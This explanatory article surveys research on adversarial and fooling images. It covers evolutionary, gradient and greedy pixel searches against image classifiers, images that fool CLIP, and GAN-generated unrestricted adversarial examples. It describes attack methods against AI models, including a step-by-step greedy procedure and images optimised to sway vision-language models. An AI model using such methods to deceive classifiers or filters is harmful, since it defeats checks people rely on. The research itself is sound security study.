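# Fooling images, universal perturbations and the regions of pixel space where image classifiers go wrong

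## What counts as an image that fools a network?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs of the same sort. In 2013, a group from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal found that a change too faint to notice could switch the label of any photograph they tried. Other groups soon found images of static or abstract patterns that networks label with near certainty, and single fixed patterns that change the label of most photographs when added to them. Such inputs matter for security because someone may want to deceive a classifier in real use. They are also evidence about what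 a network has learned, because the same weights produce its labels for strange and ordinary images.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a picture of four pixels, whose brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255 are 56, 231, 24 and 2. With each value as a coordinate, the picture is one point in a four-dimensional space. Larger pictures need more coordinates. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have 784 (28 by 28 grey pixels), the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), and ImageNet photographs, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, have 150,528. Pixel space is the set of all possible images of a given size. Researchers often divide the values by 255, which turns the space into a cube with sides of length 1.

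Very few points in this cube are photographs. With 256 levels per value, the CIFAR-10 cube contains about 10^7,398 different images, and one picked at random is practically certain to be coloured static. Natural images seem to lie in a thin part of the cube, the data manifold, along which an image can vary in comparatively few ways. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the manifold for a single class of natural images has about 20 dimensions.

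A classifier nevertheless gives a label to every point in the cube, including images of static. The points that share a label form a decision region. Training pushes the network towards the right labels on the training photographs, of which CIFAR-10 has 50,000. It doesn't check the labels anywhere else, so the borders between regions there are a by-product of the function the network has learned.

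### Confidence

Before it gives a label, a network computes one score for each class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Stanford's CS231n course includes a worked example with three classes.

| Class | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
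|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The picture in the example shows a cat, but the classifier wrongly labels it "car" with a confidence of 0.87. Confidence here means only this softmax output. It depends only on the gaps between the scores, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing, but doubling all three raises the confidence in "car" to 0.98. Because the probabilities must also sum to 1, a three-class network cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is a probability of one third for each class.

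The decision region of a class contains every input for which that class scores highest, however small the margin. Much of the geometric work instead studies the high-confidence region of a class, the set of inputs to which the network gives that class a confidence above some threshold. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9.

### Small changes to real photographs

Whether a change to an image is small depends on the measure, and the literature mostly uses two. Both are computed from the perturbation, which is the list of changes to the pixel values. The max norm is the largest of these changes, ignoring signs. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a max norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. Shifting only one value by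 that amount leaves the max norm unchanged but lowers the Euclidean norm to 0.031.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the max norm for this reason, since a person would not rate a change to one corner pixel and a change to the entire picture as equally large. The argument for the norm comes from how computers store images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an image with 8 bits per value discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that step at every pixel. Their best-known demonstration used a limit of 0.007, which is the size of that step in the units of the network they attacked. The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is now 8/255, or eight steps.

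Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, but an approximate search was enough. In one demonstration, they altered a varied set of correctly labelled photographs so that AlexNet, an influential ImageNet network from 2012, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

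Researchers measure a network's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers report the share still labelled correctly under the strongest known attacks, and a better attack can only lower that figure. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

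The limit on a perturbation's size ensures that the original photograph's label still applies. A test photograph labelled "cat" still shows a cat after a tiny perturbation, so the network's answer can be checked against that label without anyone having to look at the perturbed image. An image that wasn't made from a labelled photograph has no such label, so there must be another way to decide whether the network's answer is wrong.

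### Three other ways to fool a network

A universal perturbation is the case closest to an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is tailored to a single image. It is one fixed pattern that changes the network's answer on most images to which it is added. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that the pattern v have a norm of at most ξ and that adding it to a randomly drawn natural image x change the network's label with probability at least 1 − δ. For ImageNet networks, they set the limit ξ at 10 in the max norm, with pixel values from 0 to 255, or at 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. An average ImageNet photograph has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so either limit is about 4% of the image's norm. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists the max-norm limit, written as 10/255, as a popular choice in later work.

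To fool a network on a new photograph, an attacker would ordinarily have to run a new search with full access to the network. An attacker who has a universal perturbation only has to add it to the photograph. The fooling rate, the measure of success, is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It differs from an error rate because it compares the network's prediction with its prediction for the original image, not with the correct label. A photograph therefore counts as fooled even if its label changes from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

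An unrestricted adversarial example does not have to be a slightly changed copy of an existing image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also make a new one, with a different font or a smaller size, that every driver recognises and a classifier misclassifies. The new sign need not be close to any sign in a dataset.

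Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that an "oracle", in practice human judgement, can label and that the classifier labels differently. This includes ordinary adversarial examples. The wider definition takes more labour to apply, because people have to supply the right answer. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" option for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the true label 99.6% of the time.

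A fooling image means nothing to a person, but a network assigns it to a class with very high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) found that such images still work on newer kinds of network. Fooling images are not made from photographs, and their makers don't limit any norm. Keeping a perturbation small preserves an image's true label, but a fooling image has no true label to preserve.

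An unrecognisable image can also be made by altering a photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual conditions by requiring a perturbation that is larger than a given size and leaves the network's answer unchanged. The pictures become coloured noise, while the network's confidence in the original label stays close to 1. Borji therefore places fooling images at the opposite end of a scale from ordinary adversarial examples, in which a small change produces a new label.

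The scale is useful for relating the two, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what a person can make out, as Borji also stresses. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel without changing the subject of the picture. Borji's measurements also show that images equally far from the originals can differ in how recognisable they are. At a Euclidean distance of 16 from the original CIFAR-10 photographs, a second network, standing in for a human viewer, still recognised 48.5% of the specially constructed images, but only about 15% of images to which Borji had added random noise of exactly the same size.

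### Errors without a right answer

A classifier must return some label even for an image that belongs to none of its classes, and on static every label is equally bad, so the error is being confident in any of them. Goodfellow and colleagues, who use the older name "rubbish class examples" for such images, say that if a classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, all of these should be close to zero. If it has a softmax output, the probabilities should be nearly uniform, which with ten classes means about 0.1 each. Goodfellow and colleagues count it as an error whenever any class gets more than 0.5.

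That figure is a convention. Salvatore and colleagues use 0.9, and Nguyen and colleagues often report images above 0.99, so a success rate for fooling images is hard to interpret without its threshold. Networks also differ in how confident they are on ordinary photographs, so a confidence of 0.9 is common for some and exceptional for others. On CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, standard networks often reach 0.95 or more, while networks trained to resist perturbations typically reach 0.6 to 0.7.

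Adding a class for rubbish images restores a right answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this by giving a network with n classes an extra class, n + 1, for fooling images. If that network gives static one of its original n labels, it has chosen the wrong label.

### Pockets or broad regions

The geometric work began with a puzzle about ordinary adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image very close to every photograph they tested, even though a network that labels nearly all new photographs correctly would seem to have its class boundaries in sensible places. Tanay and Griffin wrote that the classes appear to be well separated and yet to intersect everywhere.

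Random noise causes these errors much less effectively than perturbations designed for the network. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets", which they compared to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a real number picked at random is almost certain not to be one. Similarly, adversarial examples might lie close to every photograph but almost never turn up in a test set.

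Tanay and Griffin showed that the idea is at least coherent with a toy classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets it right, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the strong nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation, and they admitted that they did not know how often such errors occur.

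The comparison does not literally hold for a neural network. The scores of a standard network vary continuously with the pixel values, so a class that is strictly ahead at one point stays ahead throughout some small ball around it. Every such error therefore occupies a region with some volume, and the dispute is about how much. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces". A perturbation, on their account, only has to point roughly the right way and be large enough, so its direction matters more than the exact point in pixel space.

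*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) explains why the size of the regions where a network errs matters a good deal in practice. Errors at isolated points or in very thin pockets would be a minor worry, since only a guided search with full access to the network could reach them. The paper's tests with added noise pointed to larger regions. The pocket hypothesis concerned only the immediate surroundings of photographs, which make up a tiny part of the cube. Fooling images raise the broader question of how a network divides up the rest, where the high-confidence region for "cat" might be a few specks or most of the space.

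## How are fooling images made from nothing, and how well do they work?

A fooling image comes from a search that starts with an image with no content, such as static or a black square. The search repeatedly changes the image, checks the network's confidence in a chosen class, and keeps the changes that raise that confidence. The effort this takes roughly indicates how much of pixel space the high-confidence regions occupy. If the region for "cat" took up only a few tiny parts of pixel space, a search that altered pixels at random would almost never reach it.

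Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of search method. One kind needs only the network's output, which anyone who can submit images to it can see. The other needs the network's weights, which a computer can use to calculate how best to change every pixel.

### Evolving an image

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the best. They chose MAP-Elites, which can search for images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a single run, whereas most evolutionary algorithms optimize for one goal at a time and would need 1,000 runs. MAP-Elites keeps an archive of the image that has so far received the highest confidence for each class. At every step, it picks a random image from the archive, randomly alters a copy and runs the copy through the network. The network returns a confidence for every class, and the copy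 replaces the archived image for any class where its confidence is higher, so an altered copy of the starfish image can become the new baseball image.

The effect of a random alteration depends on how the algorithm stores the image. In the direct encoding, it stores every pixel value separately. An ImageNet image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel, and all of them start out random. A mutation initially has a 10% chance of changing each number, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers change independently, the images look like static throughout.

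The second encoding represents the image as a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it once for each pixel draws the whole image. Its nodes compute simple functions such as a sine wave or a bell curve. If the horizontal coordinate passes through a bell curve, the left half of the picture mirrors the right, and if the vertical coordinate passes through a sine wave, a pattern repeats from top to bottom. Mutations alter the network's nodes and connections, so a single mutation can change the entire picture in a coordinated way. The CPPNs start with no nodes between input and output and gain them over time, so the search tends to try simple patterns first.

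Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that CPPNs would yield recognisable pictures. On Picbreeder, where visitors breed CPPN images by picking the ones they like, people had already produced images that both humans and an ImageNet network could identify. When a network selected the images instead, most of the results were unrecognisable.

### Digits and photographs

The MNIST experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) that misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. For each of the ten digits, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached the same confidence after a few generations.

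AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of the direct encoding, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or above. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real validation photographs that it labelled correctly. The median for all validation photographs was 60.3%.

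Dogs and cats were the exception, and confidence was low across a long run of neighbouring classes. ImageNet has far more classes for dogs and cats than for cars, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network has seen more training images of these animals, so it may have learned to recognise them better. Alternatively, the softmax may be responsible, because a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel tends to raise the scores for other breeds too, and the probabilities have to sum to 1. If the second explanation is right, the network may give "Japanese spaniel" low confidence because its confidence is spread over many dog breeds.

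### Following the gradient

An evolutionary algorithm changes an image and then tests whether the change raised the classifier's confidence in a class. With access to the network's weights, a computer can calculate in advance how much a small increase in each pixel value would change that confidence. The list of these rates is the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, calculates all of it in one pass. Gradient ascent moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the confidence, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

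Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image, added slight random noise (standard deviation 1/255 of the pixel range), and altered the result until AlexNet gave the target class 99.99% confidence. The final images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from those made with either evolutionary encoding. Different initial noise produced different final images for the same class. Adding a penalty that pulled each image back towards the average image made the results somewhat easier to recognise, and AlexNet's average confidence in them was 98.6%.

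In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent to collect samples from high-confidence regions. They started from static, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and after each step they reset any value that had left this range. They stopped once the confidence passed 0.9. On standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the search reached this threshold while the samples still looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only with the networks most resistant to adversarial perturbations, and only for some classes.

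### One image, several networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit accidents of one network's weights. They evolved CPPN images against one network and showed them to another with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 46.0% of the MNIST images and 64.4% of the ImageNet images, averaged over both directions. Random guessing would match about 10% and 0.1% of the labels. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to 27.3% of the MNIST images and only 6.1% of the ImageNet images. When the labels agreed, the network the images were evolved against was nearly always more confident.

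Fewer images transfer when the architectures differ. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network from 2014, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. These rates are about 200 times what chance would produce, so the networks must respond to some of the same patterns.

Borji also tested whether the photographs turned into coloured noise transfer to a second network with a different architecture. The second network gave the original label to about 97% of the images on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. Borji concludes that transfer falls as the task becomes more complex. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer between networks with the same architecture, their ImageNet images transferred better than their MNIST ones. The two experiments differ in their networks and in how they made the images,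 and Borji's images may retain traces of the original photographs.

Averaging the outputs of several networks is a possible defence, because an image evolved against one network seldom fools another, but a search that takes all the networks into account can still find images that fool them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with a mean confidence of at least 90%, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. A mean of 90% over three networks requires at least 70% from each, so the images for those 231 classes fooled all three.

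### Plain noise

Within weeks of this work, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that evolution was "overkill". They generated 10,000 images of noise without any search, drawing each pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then ran the images through several MNIST classifiers and counted errors using their threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | Dataset | Noise images with a class above 0.5 | Average confidence on these |
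|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, no hidden layers | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network, softmax output | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has only one layer of weights, so the failure doesn't require depth. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the nearly linear way all these models respond to their input. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, made no errors on the noise.

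Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 to 1, but about half the values in such a noise sample are negative and another sixth are above 1, so most of each sample is outside the range that a real image can have. The samples also have a Euclidean norm of about 28, as great as that of a completely white image, which has the largest norm of any valid MNIST image. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves expect confidence to grow with the norm. Their experiment shows that the network is confident far from its training data, but the 98.35% is not an estimate of how often it would be confident about a random point inside the cube.

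Noise alone also gives no control over the label. On MNIST, 45.3% of the network's errors were "5" and none were "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Nguyen and colleagues had attempted the harder task of finding an image for every class. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a noise sample one step along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for "frog" and "truck", and worked 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class. Even for "airplane", an attacker who keeps drawing new samples would need about four on average.

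From this they concluded that the symmetry and repetition in the evolved images came from the CPPN encoding and were not necessary for fooling a network. The evidence supports this conclusion for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and LeNet's quick failure on directly encoded static also supports it. They did not settle whether ImageNet needs a stronger search, because with 1,000 classes a change that raises one class's score can accidentally raise another's even more.

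### A few pixels on a plain background

Static fills every pixel of an image, and a long search can produce structure in it that people overlook. To avoid such structure, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, made "sparse fooling images". Each has a single background colour and a small number of altered pixels, between 1 and 125 in the main experiments.

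The search for pixels uses differential evolution, which combines existing candidates instead of mutating them at random. Each candidate lists the positions and colours of the pixels to alter. The algorithm takes three candidates and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. The result replaces an existing candidate if the network gives it higher confidence. With 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, one search evaluates about 1.5 million images.

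On CIFAR-10, five pixels on a plain background were often enough to make a fooling image. VGG16, a convolutional network, classified a black image as "cat" with 62% confidence and "frog" with 35%, with close to 0% for everything else. With five well-chosen pixels added to the black background, the average confidence was 99% for each of the ten classes. Some backgrounds needed no altered pixels. VGG16 labelled a plain red image "plane" with 97% confidence, and ResNet50, a deeper network, labelled a plain green one "plane" with 99%.

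No search found a way to make VGG16 label a blue image "car" by altering up to 125 pixels, and ResNet50 needed more than five altered pixels for several classes even when the starting image was black. A different method did produce blue images that VGG16 labelled "car". It searched for a sparse change that would give the network's second-to-last layer nearly the same values as a photograph of a car, with no fixed limit on the number of pixels. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to the search method. The networks in these experiments were fairly weak, labelling only 80% to 84% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

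Kumano and colleagues prove that such images exist for some simple models, and a linear classifier with two classes shows why so few pixels can be enough. The softmax confidence in class 1 reaches 0.9 when its score leads that of class 2 by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. On a black image, both scores are zero if the classifier has no constant terms. Turning a pixel white adds that pixel's weight to each score, so the lead changes by the difference between the two weights. An image with k white pixels can therefore reach a confidence of 0.9 if the k largest differences add up to at least 2.2. This condition does not require the white pixels to form a recognizable shape or the image to resemble the training images.

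For deeper networks, Kumano and colleagues point to max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact position. In a comparison of four small architectures, sparse images worked best against the convolutional network that used max pooling.

On ImageNet, however, almost all five-pixel attacks on a ResNet-50 failed. Five pixels make up only 0.01% of an ImageNet image, compared with about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Dogs and cats were again among the hardest classes, and Kumano and colleagues also suspect that the network's confidence is split among related breeds. A much longer search, with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, found a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence.

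### A greedy search on newer networks

Gupta and colleagues returned to ImageNet in December 2025 with an even simpler procedure, named SPOOF after their paper. It keeps one image per class, with no population and no gradients:

1. Start with a black image and choose a target class.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour channels.
3. Set that channel to a random value between 0 and 1.
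4. Run the image through the network. If the confidence in the target class has risen, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of 50,000 queries runs out.

They compared SPOOF with the two evolutionary methods of Nguyen and colleagues on AlexNet, the original target; ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network from 2015; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, a 2020 design that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to one another. They ran each evolutionary method first with its original budget, which works out at 2,000 queries per class for the CPPN encoding and 8,000 for the direct one, and then with 50,000 to match SPOOF.

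| Network | Method and queries per class | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN, 2,000 | 90.8% | 93.4% | 100% | 2.81 |
| AlexNet | CPPN, 50,000 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 73.80 |
| AlexNet | Direct, 8,000 | 25.9% | 65.4% | 100% | 0.42 |
| AlexNet | Direct, 50,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100% | 1.92 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.9% | 89.1% | 2.35% | 0.20 |
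| ResNet-50 | CPPN, 2,000 | 51.6% | 87.0% | 100% | 2.84 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, 50,000 | 81.8% | 97.1% | 100% | 75.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, 8,000 | 28.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, 50,000 | 79.5% | 96.4% | 100% | 3.06 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF, 50,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 1.25% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, 2,000 | 79.5% | 93.9% | 100% | 2.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, 50,000 | 92.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 77.80 |
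| ViT-B/16 | Direct, 8,000 | 95.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct, 50,000 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 6.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF, 50,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.62% | 1.65 |

A class evidently counts as fooled once the target label ranks first, even if confidence is low. On AlexNet, the shorter direct search fooled 65.4% of the classes with a median confidence of only 25.9%.

In the AlexNet rows, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the wide gap between the two encodings at the original budgets, with medians of 90.8% for CPPN patterns and 25.9% for static, compared with 88.1% and 21.6% in 2014. At 50,000 queries the gap disappears, and static does slightly better than CPPN patterns. AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2014 mostly because the search stopped too early. Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore right that a search doesn't need the regular patterns of a CPPN, even on ImageNet, although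 it needs many more queries there than on MNIST.

SPOOF's main advantages are that it changes few pixels and runs quickly. A change of 1.25% on ResNet-50 amounts to about 630 of the 50,176 pixels, with the rest of the image left black. The search for all 1,000 classes took 35 minutes, compared with 75 hours for the longer CPPN run. On AlexNet, however, SPOOF failed on about one class in nine, which the median doesn't show. Its mean confidence there was 75.4%, compared with 93.8% for the direct encoding with the same number of queries.

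SPOOF works a little more slowly from a white canvas than from a black one, and it does worst from random static. The direct encoding also starts from static, so some of SPOOF's lead over it on ResNet-50 may come from the black canvas rather than the greedy rule. On the ten MNIST digits, SPOOF reached 99.68% against LeNet using about an eighth as many queries as the evolutionary methods, but it had to change 21% of the pixels.

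### Why the transformer was easiest to fool

Under SPOOF, the median confidence of ViT-B/16 passed 95% after 13,700 queries, much sooner than that of either convolutional network. With the direct encoding, 8,000 queries brought ViT-B/16 to 95.1% but both convolutional networks to less than 30%.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the noisy parts of pixel space contain many images that ViT-B/16 classifies with high confidence, so that a random search soon finds one. Their figures fit this. SPOOF keeps a change only if it raises the confidence, and in the same number of attempts it altered nearly three times as many pixels on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, so a larger share of its random changes must have helped. But this doesn't explain why training produced these regions, and Gupta and colleagues don't test a mechanism. Their comparison includes only one transformer, so it can't separate the effect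 of the architecture from that of the training.

CPPN patterns fooled AlexNet with higher confidence than they fooled ViT-B/16 at both budgets, 90.8% against 79.5% and then 99.2% against 92.4%. The transformer is especially vulnerable to scattered, unstructured pixels. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the final layer of each network with fooling images as an extra class, SPOOF still reached a median above 97% on all three, given up to 150,000 queries.

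### Models that connect images and text

Many newer vision systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a caption into two vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how well they match by their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. To classify an image with CLIP, one compares it with a caption for each class and picks the best match. A photograph and a fitting caption typically score only about 0.3.

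Salvatore and colleagues started from static and ran gradient ascent on a version of CLIP until the similarity between image and caption reached 0.6, twice the usual value for a real photograph. The resulting images looked like noise. The method reached the same score for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

A softmax classifier can't give an image a confidence above 0.5 in two classes at once, but CLIP's similarities have no such limit, so one image can match many captions. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for such images in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. At each step, they changed the pixels to improve the match with the worst-matching caption. An image that started as random noise reached a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 with each of ten famous paintings' titles. The paintings themselves scored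 between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

CLIP rated one unrecognisable image, made to match 25 ImageNet class labels, a better match for those labels than 99.92% of the real validation photographs of the same classes. In an image search, it would probably come first for any of the 25 labels. It also beat 87.3% of the photographs on average for the other 975 labels, which were not used to make it. A version of the method that needed no access to CLIP's weights reached 97.92% on the 25 targeted labels. It used an evolutionary algorithm to improve a list of numbers shorter than the list of pixel values. The image decoder of Stable Diffusion, a picture-generating system, then turned that list into an image.

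Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a known effect of CLIP's training, which leaves images and captions in separate areas of their shared space. Real photographs can't score much above 0.3 for similarity to their captions, so there is plenty of room for an artificial image to score higher. Two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable, though for these the search for fooling images started from a photograph.

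Gradient searches from a blank image can also find pixel patterns that strongly affect the vision-language models of 2026, which take pictures and text and reply in text. *SKILL.PNG* (Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues, 2026) starts from a uniform grey square and adjusts its pixels so that a model gives better answers when the square accompanies a question. On a travel-planning test, the score of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 24.7% to 62.5%. An image of random noise of the same size left the score at 24.7%, which is about what any reply would earn, because roughly a quarter of the test items accept every answer. The experiment measures how an image changes a model's replies, not whether the model mistakes it for a familiar object, so the results can't be compared with fooling rates for classifiers.

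## Can realistic images that networks misread be generated from scratch?

A classifier can also misread a synthetic image that people recognise. Such an image is called an unrestricted adversarial example, and finding one requires a search limited to recognisable images. Changing pixels freely usually produces static, so Song and colleagues searched over the inputs of an image generator instead.

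### Searching a generator's inputs

Song and colleagues used the generator from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In their version, the generator also receives a class label, such as the digit 3, and an auxiliary classifier learns to label real and generated images. Training pushes the generator towards images that the auxiliary classifier gives the same label. The label then determines which digit appears, and the latent vector determines the rest, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes.

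To attack a classifier f, the method fixes the label at the true class, called the source, and picks a random latent vector z⁰ with m numbers. Starting there, it looks for a vector z that minimises

L = −log f(target | image) + λ₁ · (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(source | image)

where c is the auxiliary classifier and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term shrinks as f becomes more confident in the wrong class, the target. The second penalises any number in z that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without it, searches from different starting points might all end at the same picture. The third keeps the auxiliary classifier confident in the source class, so that the picture still shows the intended digit.

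The third term works only if the auxiliary classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as f. Song and colleagues assume that the two are fairly independent, but they count an image as a success only if a majority of their human raters choose the source class.

### Guarantees with a fixed radius

Song and colleagues first targeted two certified MNIST networks. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the network's answer on a particular image. For perturbations of up to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the proofs capped the success rate of any attack at 35.0% for one network and 5.8% for the other. The team generated 1,000 images per digit that each network misread, and raters confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them. For the digit 1, they confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%. Because the networks had misread every image in the sample, these percentages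 measure how often raters saw the intended digit, not how often a search fails to find an error.

The other networks attacked had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it. For these networks, the search targeted a specific wrong class, with 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of small perturbations | Success of generated images | Same, with slight noise added |
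|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, sorted by gender) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, because the small perturbations could be aimed at any wrong label but had to stay within a size limit.

These results don't contradict the certificates. A certificate covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one image, and a newly generated 3 is outside the neighbourhood of every 3 in the dataset. Two people's handwritten 3s differ by far more than 0.1 at many pixels. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* how little of pixel space these neighbourhoods cover. Around an ImageNet test image, a limit of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 leaves each pixel at most 32 of its 256 values. With 52,441 pixels and 40,152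 test images, the neighbourhoods contain at most 40,152 × (1/8)^52,441 of all possible images, or less than one in 10^47,000. (The paper prints 10^4,494, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The images outside the neighbourhoods are mostly static, but they include nearly every recognisable picture that isn't in the test set.

A NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues called the comparison with these defences somewhat misleading, because they were designed only for small perturbations. The reviewer thought it more natural to train the classifier on the generated images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that such adversarial training quickly defeats Song's method, because the generator never changes and the classifier can learn to label its images correctly. The same defence failed when the attacker trained the generator on the target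 classifier. That attack succeeded 80% of the time and also worked on ImageNet.

### A contest for unrestricted attacks

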